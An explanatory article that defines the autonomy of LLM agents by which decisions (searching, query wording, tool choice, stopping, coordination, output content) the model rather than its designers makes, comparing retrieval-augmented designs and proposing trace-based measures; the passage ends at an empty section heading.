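# Defining the autonomy of LLM agents by the choices they make: retrieval, tool use, instructions and content

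## What does it mean to define an agent's autonomy operationally?

Autonomy over procedure is the degree to which a large language model, rather than its designer's code or prompt, determines how a task gets done. People also call an AI system autonomous when it runs without anyone's approval or finishes hard tasks unaided. A system can have a lot of one of these properties and very little of the others.

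An operational definition specifies what to observe or count to decide whether, or how far, a term applies. An operational definition of fever, for example, specifies where to put the thermometer and which reading counts as a fever. For autonomy over procedure, the things to count are decision points, which are the places in a task where someone or something has to make a choice, such as how to word the next search or when to stop.

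### Models, tools and the software around them

A large language model (LLM) generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text so far. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* (Bassan, Amberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that these predictions are based on statistical likelihood rather than factual correctness. The input text, called the prompt, usually contains standing instructions, some context and the task. Generation also involves some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs.

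An LLM outputs only text, which cannot open a database by itself, so the model uses tool calls. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how these work, step by step. The model writes text that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a search tool and the words to search for. The surrounding software runs the tool. The result can then go into the next prompt, and the model continues from there.

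That surrounding software, called the harness, runs the tool calls, keeps the context and enforces limits. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating a harness and a model together. This matters for autonomy because the same model can have many choices in one harness and almost none in another. The trace is the record of a run, including its outputs, tool calls and results.

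Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means generating text from documents fetched for the task as well as from what the model learned in training. In the common form, software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. It does the same to the user's question, fetches the nearest chunks and puts them in the prompt. Weber notes that the model plays no part in these steps and formulates an answer from the chunks it is given. In "agentic" RAG, search is a tool, and the model's output determines what to look for.

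The same difference applies to whole systems. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which predefined code paths direct the models and tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. A workflow may branch, but its designer has written every branch in advance. An agent runs in a loop, and *What are agents?*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, presents a short version of it. The memory starts with only the user's task. The model's output names the next action, the harness executes it, and both the action and its result are added to the memory. This repeats until the model's output ends the loop. Developers commonly also add a hard stop, such as a maximum number of rounds, so code still makes some of the decisions in an agent.

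In a multi-agent system, several model instances with separate roles or contexts work on one task. The number of instances does not measure how much any of them chooses.

### Why "autonomous" needs a measurement

Surveys of the terminology agree that it is inconsistent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, argue that the lack of a standard definition of "agent" makes research hard to compare and reproduce. They compare OpenAI's definition, which emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently on a user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which emphasizes that the model directs its own process. Weber finds that some authors call any prompt-and-response component an agent, while others require tools, planning or some control over the flow of execution. The narrower sense is more useful for questions about choice. In this sense, an agent is a system in which a model chooses its next action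 in a loop, using the results of earlier actions.

There are several reasonable definitions of "autonomy", and they measure different things. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines it as the highest task complexity at which an agent succeeds from start to finish, above a set success rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as how independently an agent acts without human intervention, so pausing for approval lowers it. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use two ideas. They distinguish agents by their adaptive decision making, as opposed to "following a set plan". But they define an agent's level of autonomy, following *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), as the extent to which it operates without user involvement.

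Suppose a program runs every night unattended, follows the same twenty steps in the same order, and completes a difficult job. It scores high on absence of intervention and task complexity, but close to zero on choice of procedure. Two teams that both report "high autonomy" may therefore have built very different systems, and further testing won't make their reports comparable until they say what they observed.

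The label "agentic" does not help much either. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced where model outputs go in 40 popular open-source agentic systems, including coding assistants, research tools and programs for financial analysis. They found 496 places in the code where a program calls a model and acts on the reply, and split the replies into 917 distinct outputs. Of these, 48% reached control flow or execution, meaning they could determine which operation ran next or run as code themselves. The rest went into stored data, into another prompt or onto a user's screen. So even in software chosen because a model takes part in its decisions, about half of the models' outputs do not directly steer the procedure.

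### The definition

When the instructions state a goal but not the steps, the more of the system's decisions the model makes, the more autonomy the system has over procedure.

A model "settles" a choice when more than one option is available and its output determines which one is taken. A model with access to a single search tool does not settle which tool to use, even if it can word its queries freely. The term does not imply intention or understanding.

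The definition includes the clause about instructions because a designer can take a choice away from the model in either the code or the prompt. The code may run a search of the transport archive as step three whatever the model produces. A designer can also put the model in an open loop with every tool available and write "third, search the transport archive" in the prompt. If the model follows that instruction, the designer has still made the choice, but someone who read only the code would miss it.

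Designers always keep some choices, such as which tools exist. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make this division explicit for what they call a multi-step agent, in which the human determines what functions exist and the system determines which to use, when and how. Autonomy over procedure concerns the system's share of these choices. It is a matter of degree, and a higher degree does not in itself make an agent better.

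### A briefing on bus fares

Suppose a city council is considering a cut in bus fares and wants a briefing. The evidence is in 5,000 documents: ridership counts, budget reports, studies of other cities, newspaper articles, and letters from residents. Three instances of the same model share the work. A searcher finds documents, an analyst works out what they imply, and a writer drafts the briefing. There are two ways to build this system.

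In the fully specified version, code sends one fixed query, "bus fare reduction ridership", to the transport department's archive and takes the top 20 results. The searcher is prompted to copy the ridership figures, revenue figures and dates from each document into a form. Code passes the forms to the analyst, whose prompt contains a formula and an instruction to run the figures through a calculator. The writer receives the answer, a template of five headings and a list of the figures to report. Then the program ends. If the fourteenth document mentions that a neighbouring city reversed its own fare cut after a year, the form has no field for that fact, and no agent investigates why it happened.

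In the open version, the agents get a one-sentence instruction to tell the council what a fare cut would probably do and how sure it can be. All three agents can search every archive, use a calculator or a spreadsheet, and send each other messages. The searcher might start with ridership, come across the reversed fare cut, put the neighbouring city's name into a new query and switch to the newspaper archive. The analyst might ask for winter figures, or report that there is too little data to support a calculation. The writer might open the briefing with the reversal or leave it out. The harness still caps the total number of tool calls.

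Both versions have three roles, tools and a division of labour. *The Future is Agentic* (2025), which deals with systems that recommend products and films, notes that a multi-agent design whose sequence is set in advance can be agentic in structure but non-autonomous in control. The fully specified briefing is such a design, and strictly speaking it is a workflow.

*FlyAOC* (2026) runs one task, compiling knowledge about fruit-fly genes from the scientific literature, through several harnesses. One is a fixed pipeline that searches, retrieves the top papers, extracts descriptions from each, matches them to standard identifiers and compiles the output. Another is a single agent that chooses tools one after another and reformulates its searches as it goes. A third divides the work among several agents. *FlyAOC* treats any gain over the pipeline as the value of adaptive behaviour.

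### The twelve decision points

The bus-fare task has far more than twelve decision points, but twelve cover the choices that matter most when comparing designs. These twelve fall into four groups.

| Group | Decision point | Fully specified version | Open version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether to search again | Code: one search only | Searcher, after reading the results |
| Retrieval | Query wording | Code: one fixed phrase | Searcher, revised as evidence comes in |
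| Retrieval | Source | Code: the transport archive | Searcher, from all archives |
| Retrieval | Number of documents | Code: the top 20 | Searcher |
| Tools | Which tool | Prompt: the calculator | Each agent, from those available |
| Tools | Arguments | Prompt: figures set into a given formula | Each agent |
| Tools | Order of calls | Code and prompt | Each agent, call by call |
| Tools | When to stop | Code: after the writer's draft | The agents, under a cap on calls |
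| Coordination | How to divide the task | Code: three set jobs | The agents, within their broad roles |
| Coordination | Which agent acts next | Code: searcher, analyst, writer | The agents, by message |
| Content | Which findings to include | Prompt: the listed figures | Writer, with the analyst's advice |
| Content | How to structure the output | Prompt: a template of five headings | Writer |

The list leaves out the choice of individual words because a language model always makes that choice, even when it fills in a form, and counting it would make every system look autonomous. The list also gives all twelve choices equal weight, although some matter more than others. Freedom to search again probably changes the briefing more than freedom to fetch 25 documents instead of 20.

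Most real systems fall between the two columns, and a few developers have published this sort of inventory for their own designs. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), a Creator agent proposes models of how a material responds to being stretched or squeezed, and an Inspector agent checks them. The developers fixed the strict alternation between the agents and the set of numerical tests available. The Creator decides how to design and train each proposed model, and the Inspector decides which tests to run and how many.

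The Inspector's verdicts also implicitly determine how many rounds of revision take place, so an LLM can control when the work stops even if no code prompts it to decide whether to stop. The developers fixed the alternation between the Creator and the Inspector because they did not trust the Creator to decide whether it needed inspecting, since even Claude Opus 4.7 produced physically invalid models in roughly one proposal in ten when left unchecked.

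### Earlier statements of the idea

The contrast between designers' rules and models' decisions is about as old as LLM agents. Händler (2023), in *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment*, described a spectrum from low autonomy, where systems rely on rules and mechanisms set by their architects, to high autonomy, where LLM-powered agents interpret, decide and act. He also distinguished automation, which is carrying out tasks without human input, from autonomy, which concerns the decisions about those tasks. By this distinction, the nightly program with its twenty steps is highly automated but has little autonomy.

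Hugging Face gives a similar definition from the programmer's side: agency is the influence of a model's output on the program's workflow, along a continuous spectrum. Mitchell and colleagues divide that spectrum into levels. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on program flow. At higher levels, it determines first which of two branches runs, then which function is called and with what arguments, then whether the program continues. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code. This scale is a close forerunner of defining autonomy by an agent's choices, but its levels track decreases in both developer-written code and user input, which need not change together.

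Bassan and colleagues come closest in wording. They describe agentic systems as receiving a high-level objective and determining which actions to take, in what order, and with which data sources and tools. That covers the goal-only instruction and much of the list above, but not the choice of what goes into the output. They also only distinguish two architectures, while a scale needs to measure how autonomous a system is. Weber gives the shortest version, "the degree of control left to an LLM", but doesn't list what that control consists of.

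*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) uses "low autonomy" and "high autonomy" as experimental conditions. An agent attempted the same 12 tasks under two styles of prompt, one brief and vague, the other specifying file paths and data formats. It passed 34 of 49 checkpoints with the detailed prompts and 24 with the vague ones. Only the instructions differed, so the experiment varies just one part of the definition.

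None of these works combines retrieval, tools, coordination, content and the wording of the instructions in a single graded definition. The working definition above takes its elements from these works, but the combination should not be credited to any of them.

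## Who decides what the system retrieves?

Four of the twelve decision points concern retrieval: whether to search again, how to word the query, which source to search and how many documents to fetch. Retrieval is adaptive when at least one of these depends on the task or on what earlier searches found. It can be adaptive even if the model makes none of these decisions, because ordinary code or a separate trained component can make them instead. The results can look much the same from the outside.

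### The four decisions, made by code and by a model

Lin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Fishing for Answers*, built both kinds of system for the same collection of more than 40,000 government documents. In their baseline, code searches once and gives the model the five closest chunks, whatever the question. In their iterative system, the model reads the results and then either writes another search call or answers, usually within a limit of five rounds. The average number of rounds rose from 1.22 at the easiest of four question difficulty levels to 2.22 at the hardest.

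The designer can still influence the decision to search again. Lin and colleagues padded the first results with irrelevant chunks while keeping the evidence incomplete, so that the model always needed another search. It searched again 95% of the time with 3,000 tokens of context, but only 25% of the time with 12,000. A designer who makes each search return more text may therefore unintentionally make the model stop searching earlier.

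When code sets the query's wording, it usually sends the user's question word for word. A model can write a better query or a worse one. One user of the government system had left a company three years earlier and asked about recovering housing fund contributions. The model searched for time limits on withdrawals after resignation, which is a different procedure, and got the wrong rules. Lin and colleagues call this query drift. They reduced it by having code send the user's original question alongside the model's first query, so the model writes only one of the two queries in the first round. This raised the score on the easiest questions from 86.5 to 90.0 out of 100.

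*Agent-Orchestrated Adaptive RAG* (Maharjan, Kaur and Molyet, 2026) describes a system for software operations that uses a classifier to choose the source. The classifier assigns each question to a type of document, such as incident reports, and the software filters the collection by that type before searching it. A model chooses the source when each archive is a separate tool, as in the open version of the bus-fare briefing. Many retrieval experiments supply only one collection, so nobody chooses a source during the run, and a scorer should leave the entry blank instead of crediting the model.

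The number of documents retrieved is usually a constant such as five, but code can also vary it. Lin and colleagues also tried filling a token budget. Suppose chunk $i$ has relevance $r_i$ and length $t_i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the code includes the chunk and 0 otherwise. The code aims to maximize $\sum r_i x_i$ while keeping $\sum t_i x_i$ under a limit such as 32,000 tokens. The number of chunks varies by question, although no model chooses it.

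Models seem to rarely choose how many documents to retrieve. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to a research search service, which lets the caller ask for anything from 1 to 100 documents. The number changed between searches in only 1.35% of sessions. Almost half of all sessions had just one query, so the number could not have changed, but even without those the share would be under 3%. Ning and colleagues suspect that many developers hard-code the number. The logs don't include the agents' prompts or code, though, so a model that asked for ten documents every time would look the same as a hard-coded number.

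### From fixed passages to queries the model writes

Early RAG systems used the user's input as the only query and then generated the whole answer. Some later ones retrieved at fixed intervals, for example every 16 tokens, using the last 16 tokens as the query. This produced many more searches, but the model still did not decide when to search.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tied retrieval to the model's confidence. Their system, FLARE, works one sentence at a time:

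1. The model drafts the next sentence without new documents.
2. Software checks the probability that the model gave to each token in the draft.
3. If every probability is at or above a threshold θ, the draft stands.
4. If any probability is lower, software turns the draft into a query and retrieves documents, and the model writes the sentence again.

The system never retrieves when θ is 0, and it retrieves for every sentence when θ is 1. The software makes the query either by deleting the low-confidence words or by asking a second model for a question that the low-confidence phrase would answer. If the draft names the wrong university for Joe Biden, for example, the query becomes a question about which university he attended.

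In FLARE, the model's probabilities affect whether a search happens, but the designer sets the threshold that triggers one. Jiang and colleagues also tried a version in which the model writes search commands in the middle of its answer, so that it decides both when to search and how to word the query. They found that these queries might not be reliable and preferred the threshold. They were using GPT-3.5, so their judgment applies to the models of early 2023.

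Later that year, in *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained the model itself to signal when to retrieve. They added special "reflection" tokens to its vocabulary, including a group that indicates whether to retrieve before the next sentence. If the model outputs "yes", the retriever searches with the input and the previous sentence. The model then writes a candidate continuation for each retrieved passage and uses other reflection tokens to grade the candidates for relevance, support and usefulness. To create the training data, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label examples, trained a smaller critic model on the labels, and used the critic to insert reflection tokens into 150,000 training examples.

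Self-RAG's model has learned to call for documents, but Asai and colleagues also set a threshold for retrieval. On most tasks, the system retrieves when the "yes" token has a probability above 0.2. They lowered the threshold to 0 for a task that required citations. Changing the threshold greatly changed how often the system searched. The model doesn't write the query, and the designers fixed the number of passages.

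*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) uses a small classifier, instead of the answering model, to decide whether to retrieve. The classifier reads the question and assigns it to one of three routes, which code then runs: answer without retrieval, retrieve once, or retrieve repeatedly.

By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to train models to run their own searches. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists eleven systems that learn whether to search or rely on the model's existing knowledge, including Search-R1, R1-Searcher and DeepResearcher. In Search-R1, the model reasons, writes a query, reads the results, and either writes another query or answers (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, *A Picture of Agentic Search*, 2026).

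*A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) needs no such training. It gives an existing model three tools: keyword search finds exact words, semantic search finds sentences with a similar meaning, and a reading tool returns the full text of a chunk of about 1,000 tokens. The two search tools return only short snippets, so the model chooses which chunks to read in full. It calls one tool per round until it answers or reaches a cap. If it reaches the cap, the harness prompts it to answer with what it has.

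In all of these designs the designers chose the collection, so the table covers only the other three decisions.

| Design | Whether to search again | Query wording | Number of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed passages | Code: one search only | Code: the user's question | Code |
| FLARE | Model's token probabilities, with a designer's threshold | Software, from the model's draft | Code |
| Self-RAG | Model's retrieval token, with a designer's threshold | Software, from the input and last sentence | Code |
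| Adaptive-RAG | Trained router, before any search | Code, with the model's interim text on the repeated route | Code |
| Search-R1 | Model | Model | Code |
| A-RAG | Model, under a cap | Model | Partly the model |

### Active and agentic retrieval

The terms "active RAG" and "agentic RAG" are confusing because both suggest that the model is in charge. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula et al., 2026), a systematization of research on agentic RAG, separates the two. In active RAG, such as FLARE, the system writes its answer from start to finish and determines along the way when to retrieve information to fill local gaps.

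In agentic RAG, the model decides at each step of a loop whether to retrieve, reason, use another tool or stop. It follows a policy, written $\pi(a_t \mid M_t)$, that selects an action $a_t$ given the memory $M_t$ at step $t$. Mishra and colleagues consider four properties necessary: a feedback loop, queries generated from the current memory, a retriever that the model calls as a tool, and memory that persists between steps.

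An agentic system can take steps that add no text to the answer, such as discarding poor results and trying a different query. FLARE can rewrite a doubtful sentence, but it never returns to one it has accepted. Agentic RAG also makes stopping an explicit action, so the model can decide when it has enough evidence. Active RAG has no such action and stops when the text is complete.

### The three criteria in A-RAG

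Du and colleagues propose three tests of whether a RAG method is truly agentic:

- **Autonomous strategy:** the model can choose and organize its own high-level approach, including whether, when and how to retrieve, break down the question, verify or re-plan. A single prescribed workflow fails this test, and so does a method in which external rules, classifiers or evaluators make most of these decisions.
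- **Iterative execution:** the method can run for several rounds, and the number of rounds can change with intermediate results.
- **Interleaved tool use:** each tool call depends on what earlier calls returned, in a loop of reasoning and action, and the tools don't always run in the same order.

The paper rates 18 methods on three criteria: strategy, iterative execution and interleaving. Each method meets a criterion, fails it or is a boundary case. Plain RAG fails all three, as do the six methods that organize documents into graphs or trees or compress them into a memory. Self-RAG fails on strategy but meets the other two. FLARE and Adaptive-RAG fail on strategy and are boundary cases on the other two. IRCoT, which uses each sentence of the model's reasoning as the next query, fails on strategy, meets iterative execution and is a boundary case on interleaving. Two multi-agent methods, MA-RAG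 and RAGentA, meet iterative execution and are boundary cases on the other two. Only A-RAG meets all three.

The scores for Self-RAG and FLARE on interleaved tool use are hard to reconcile. Each system has one retriever, and its software builds the query from text the model has produced and compares a probability with a threshold set by the designer. Earlier documents affect later searches only through the text the model wrote after reading them. Self-RAG's model also produces an explicit signal to retrieve, but who decides to retrieve is a question of strategy, not interleaving. The two systems should probably get the same score on interleaving, and "boundary case" fits both better than a clear pass.

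A-RAG's status as the only method to meet every criterion also depends on which methods were compared. Du and colleagues cite Search-R1 and R1-Searcher and group them with methods whose workflows stay fixed after the design stage, but do not score them. As Pezzuti and colleagues describe it, Search-R1 would meet the criteria for iteration and interleaving. There is also a good case that it meets the criterion for strategy, because the model learns when to search and what to search for. A-RAG is a clear example of agentic retrieval, but probably not the only one.

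The criteria are also less detailed than the four decision points. A method can meet all three criteria even when code sets the source and the number of documents.

### What A-RAG achieved

Du and colleagues tested A-RAG with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. Three of the benchmarks, MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, contain questions that require facts from several documents. A fourth, GraphRAG-Bench, requires longer answers about medical texts and novels. The table gives the percentage of GPT-5-mini's answers that the same model, acting as judge, marked correct.

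| Method | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Medical | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, five chunks | 52.8 | 81.2 | 50.2 | 86.1 | 70.6 |
| Best other existing method | 62.4 | 86.2 | 87.2 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| A-RAG with one search tool | 66.2 | 90.8 | 70.6 | 92.7 | 80.4 |
| A-RAG with three tools | 74.1 | 94.5 | 89.7 | 93.1 | 85.3 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the full version of A-RAG came first on three of the five datasets. HippoRAG2, a graph-based method with a fixed retrieval algorithm, beat it on HotpotQA (80.7 to 77.1) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (64.7 to 60.2). GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, gained less than GPT-5-mini from running its own searches and from extra rounds. When Du and colleagues raised the cap on rounds from 5 to 20 on 300 MuSiQue questions, accuracy rose by about 4% with GPT-4o-mini and about 8% with GPT-5-mini.

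The version with one search tool is most comparable to plain RAG because both search by similarity of meaning. But on MuSiQue it retrieved about 56,000 tokens per question, against 5,400 for plain RAG, so some of its gain may come from reading ten times as much. The full version retrieved only about 5,700 tokens and did better still, so volume probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But the full version also had different tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model's choices.

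### A router that adapts while the model chooses nothing

Adaptive-RAG is a hard case for the definition. Jeong and colleagues trained its router by running sample questions through all three routes (no retrieval, one search and repeated searches) and labelling each question with the simplest route that produced a correct answer. If every route failed, they used the type of benchmark to choose the label, assigning one search to single-document questions and repeated searches to multi-document ones. The trained router chose the right label about 54.5% of the time. It sent 8.6% of questions to no retrieval, 53.3% to one search and 38.1% to repeated searches.

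The number of retrieval steps varies a lot with the task. With one answering model, it averaged 1.00 on Natural Questions, a single-document benchmark, and 3.55 on HotpotQA. The router chooses the route for each question before any retrieval, based only on the question, and the answering model cannot change that choice. If the answering model were replaced and the router kept, every question would still take the same route.

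One could count the router's choices as autonomy because the router is a small language model, its output determines which branch runs, and nobody wrote its rule by hand. But by the same reasoning, plain top-five RAG would count as autonomous, because most modern retrievers are also trained neural networks whose output determines which passages come back.

The definition should count only choices made by the model that receives the goal and works on the task. A trained router is part of the procedure the designer built around that model, so the scorer should mark its decision as "router", give the answering model no credit for it, and record separately that retrieval is adaptive. Du and colleagues' strategy criterion treats external classifiers the same way. The answering model earns partial credit when the router chooses repeated retrieval, because the model's interim text helps form later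 queries and retrieval continues until the model reaches an answer.

If the router is a large language model that receives the task and picks a route, that one choice counts toward the model's autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues rank choosing a branch low on their scale.

Maharjan and colleagues call their 2026 system agent-orchestrated, but the orchestrator follows written rules. It sends simple questions to direct retrieval and complex ones to a component that splits them into sub-questions, and it allows at most two retries after a failed check. It sent about 5% of questions about software operations to the splitting component, compared with roughly 16% of questions in MuSiQue. That component has some autonomy over query wording, but only for the questions that the rules send to it.

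### Measuring retrieval choices in a trace

Pezzuti and colleagues record the query, the ranked documents and the model's reasoning text for every round of search. If these records also show whether code or the model wrote each query, and why the search ended, a scorer can calculate three measures: the share of queries the model wrote, how much the number of retrieval rounds varies across tasks, and the share of tasks on which the model ended the search.

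Suppose three systems each answer the same five questions about bus fares. The fixed system always searches twice. In the routed system, a classifier sets the number of search rounds and code takes the queries from a prepared list. In the model-run system, code sends the user's question as the first query, the model writes any later ones, and the harness stops it after four rounds.

| Measure | Fixed | Routed | Model-run |
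|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds on the five questions | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 |
| Average rounds | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of rounds | 0 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Queries the model wrote | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Searches the model ended | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

All three systems average two rounds. The routed system has the widest spread even though its answering model made no retrieval decisions, so the spread is informative only alongside the other two measures. In the model-run system, code wrote five of the ten queries, the first for each question, and the cap ended the search that reached four rounds.

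The same calculation works on published figures for the government-document system, where code adds one query to the first round. If every question gets at least one round, the model wrote about 55% of the queries at the easiest level (1.22 of every 2.22) and 69% at the hardest (2.22 of every 3.22).

A narrow spread in the number of searches per question can also mislead. Pezzuti and colleagues ran Search-R1 with a 3-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model. On HotpotQA, the smaller model averaged 0.05 searches per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, while the larger one averaged between 1.36 and 1.66, depending on the retriever. Both were equally free to search, but the smaller model almost never did, so its trace looks much like that of a system without retrieval.

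Raw query counts also overstate how many different choices a model makes. Ning and colleagues labelled about 339,000 changes from one query to the next and found that 32% were near-duplicates, which mostly retrieved the same documents. *ITER* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 26,482 runs of a research agent that received ten documents per search. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new on the second search, but only 3.9 from the eighth search onward. A scorer can therefore report the share of new documents alongside the number of queries.

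Another useful measure is how much later queries draw on earlier results. Ning and colleagues calculate the fraction of newly added words in each query that occur in documents the agent has already retrieved. If the bus-fare searcher retrieves a document about a neighbouring city's reversed fare cut and adds that city's name to its next query, the name counts. The fraction averaged 54%, with 78% for queries that narrowed the search and 21% for near-duplicates. A match doesn't prove that the document prompted the new word, since the model could have produced it without the document, and the measure misses paraphrases.

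These figures measure how much a model chooses but provide little information about how well it chooses. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) distinguishes the mistake of searching when the model already has reliable information from the mistake of going ahead without it. More searching is often a sign of trouble. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on the same questions and found that, where they disagreed, the ones with correct answers had made 14 fewer searches on average and found far more of the relevant documents. By the definition used here, an agent that keeps searching without success can have as much autonomy over retrieval as one that finds the right document on its second attempt.

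## When is tool use iterative rather than scripted?

Tool use is iterative when the model makes repeated calls and chooses each one based on earlier results. It is scripted when the designer has fixed the sequence in advance, however long it is. This distinction applies whether the agent is searching, running a calculation, opening a file or testing code.

### The loop of action and observation

Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced the loop in *ReAct* (2022), and the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) credits their method with underpinning most tool use of this kind. At step $t$, the model receives a context

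$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is an observation, such as the result of a tool call. The model then selects the action $a_t$. The context holds every earlier result, so any of them can affect that choice.

In ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), the model can write free-text thoughts between its actions. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the context and can influence later actions.

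For question answering, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given phrase, and "finish" submitted an answer and ended the run. The model chose the tool, the arguments and when to stop, within a limit of seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark. If a run reached the limit without an answer, one version of the system switched to a majority vote over answers produced without tools. The designers' step limit triggers this switch, although Yao and colleagues describe the model as deciding when to switch.

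The prompt also supplied some of the procedure through worked examples, six for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, in which people had written out the thoughts and actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed ReAct's success in a text-based household game to how closely the examples resembled the tasks, rather than to alternating reasoning and action. If that is right, a model in an open loop may still be following a procedure that someone demonstrated.

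### Four grades of tool use

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks tool use from a single call, to a predefined sequence, to selecting tools as the case evolves. The next level covers systems that verify and revise their own work. Because a designer can also script verification, a better top level for measuring choice would be the system's control over when to stop.

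| Grade | What the model settles | In the bus-fare briefing |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed call | At most the arguments | Code searches the transport archive once |
| Fixed chain | At most the arguments of each call | Search, then form, then calculator, every time |
| Selection among tools | Which tool comes next, given the results so far | The searcher finds the reversed fare cut and turns to the newspaper archive |
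| Control over stopping | Whether to make another call or finish | The analyst reports that the data are too thin and makes no more calls |

A system can control when it stops without choosing among tools. Search-R1's model has only a search tool, but it decides when to stop searching. Conversely, a harness could let a model choose among ten tools but always stop it after five calls. A scorer should therefore record control over stopping separately from choice of tools.

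These grades do not track complexity, because a very elaborate system can leave the model fewer choices than a simple loop does. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* orders its three patterns of tool use by complexity and puts workflow-based orchestration at the top, above the closed loop. In workflow-based orchestration, however, explicit structures govern the order of the calls.

### Replacing one tool result

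One way to check whether results steer a system is to change a result and watch the next call:

1. Stop a recorded run just after a tool result.
2. Replace that result with a plausible but different one, and leave everything before it unchanged.
3. Let the system continue, and compare its next call with the original.

Suppose the searcher has just read that a neighbouring city reversed its fare cut, and its next query asks why. The tester replaces that result with an article reporting that the city kept the cut. If the searcher now asks about long-term ridership instead, the article probably caused the change. If the query stays the same, the result apparently had no effect on that step. The tester should replace a result that ought to affect the next query, because a sensible agent would ignore a change in an irrelevant document.

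Researchers have used similar interventions for other purposes. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, leaves the environment unchanged but shows the agent an outdated or empty observation at a set point. *Reframe* (2026) keeps the model's image-cropping call the same, changes only the image returned, and measures the model's answer. Because it allows no further calls, it can show whether the model uses the result but not whether the result affects the model's next steps.

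The model must also reason again after a tool result is replaced. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) compared pairs of histories that differed only in whether a log file started out locked. When the experimenters held each model's written reasoning fixed, switching the history changed whether the model moved the file in at most two of about 100 pairs. The action followed the reasoning, even when the reasoning contradicted the history. A tester who replaces a result but keeps the old reasoning could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent ignores its tools.

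### Separating a response from chance

The next call may also change because generation involves randomness. Yagubyan (2026, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*) ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.87 for the sequences of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. For deliberately vague tasks, the similarity of the arguments fell to 0.52. A single before-and-after comparison would therefore often show a difference even if nothing had been replaced.

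Such variation between runs is not evidence of choice. Some of it is trivial, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice". And a model that picks the same sensible tool in all ten runs has still chosen it, if other tools were available.

The remedy is a control like the one in *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests repairs to failed runs. Its "paired placebo" restores the recorded state, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue with fresh samples. The same control works for a replaced result. The tester continues the run several times from the original result and several times from the new one, then compares the two groups.

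Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, provide suitable statistics. They deleted passages from an agent's earlier reasoning instead of replacing tool results, but the calculation carries over. They sampled 16 next actions from each version of the context and measured the distance $d$ between two actions by the share of their distinct tokens that they have in common:

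$$d = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct tokens found in both actions}}{\text{distinct tokens found in at least one}}.$$

If each word is one token, the queries "fare cut ridership winter" and "fare cut ridership revenue" share three tokens out of five, so their distance is 0.4. The shift between group $A$ and group $B$ is then

$$\mathcal{E}(A,B) = 2\,\bar d_{AB} - \bar d_{AA} - \bar d_{BB},$$

where $\bar d_{AB}$ is the average distance between actions from different groups and the other two terms are the averages within each group. With averages of 0.6 between groups and 0.3 and 0.4 within them, the shift is 0.5. If the intervention makes no difference, the shift should be close to zero.

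To check whether a difference could be due to chance, Zeng and colleagues pooled the 32 actions, reassigned them to two groups at random 2,000 times and counted how often the random groups differed as much as the real ones. On a coding benchmark, deleting passages that a judge model had marked as wasteful produced a significant shift in 3.0% of turns, compared with 25.0% when they deleted all earlier reasoning. At their threshold of 0.05, about 5% of turns would show a significant shift by chance, so 3.0% is weak evidence that any particular turn changed. A tester should repeat the replaced-result test at many points before drawing conclusions.

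### Responses that come from code

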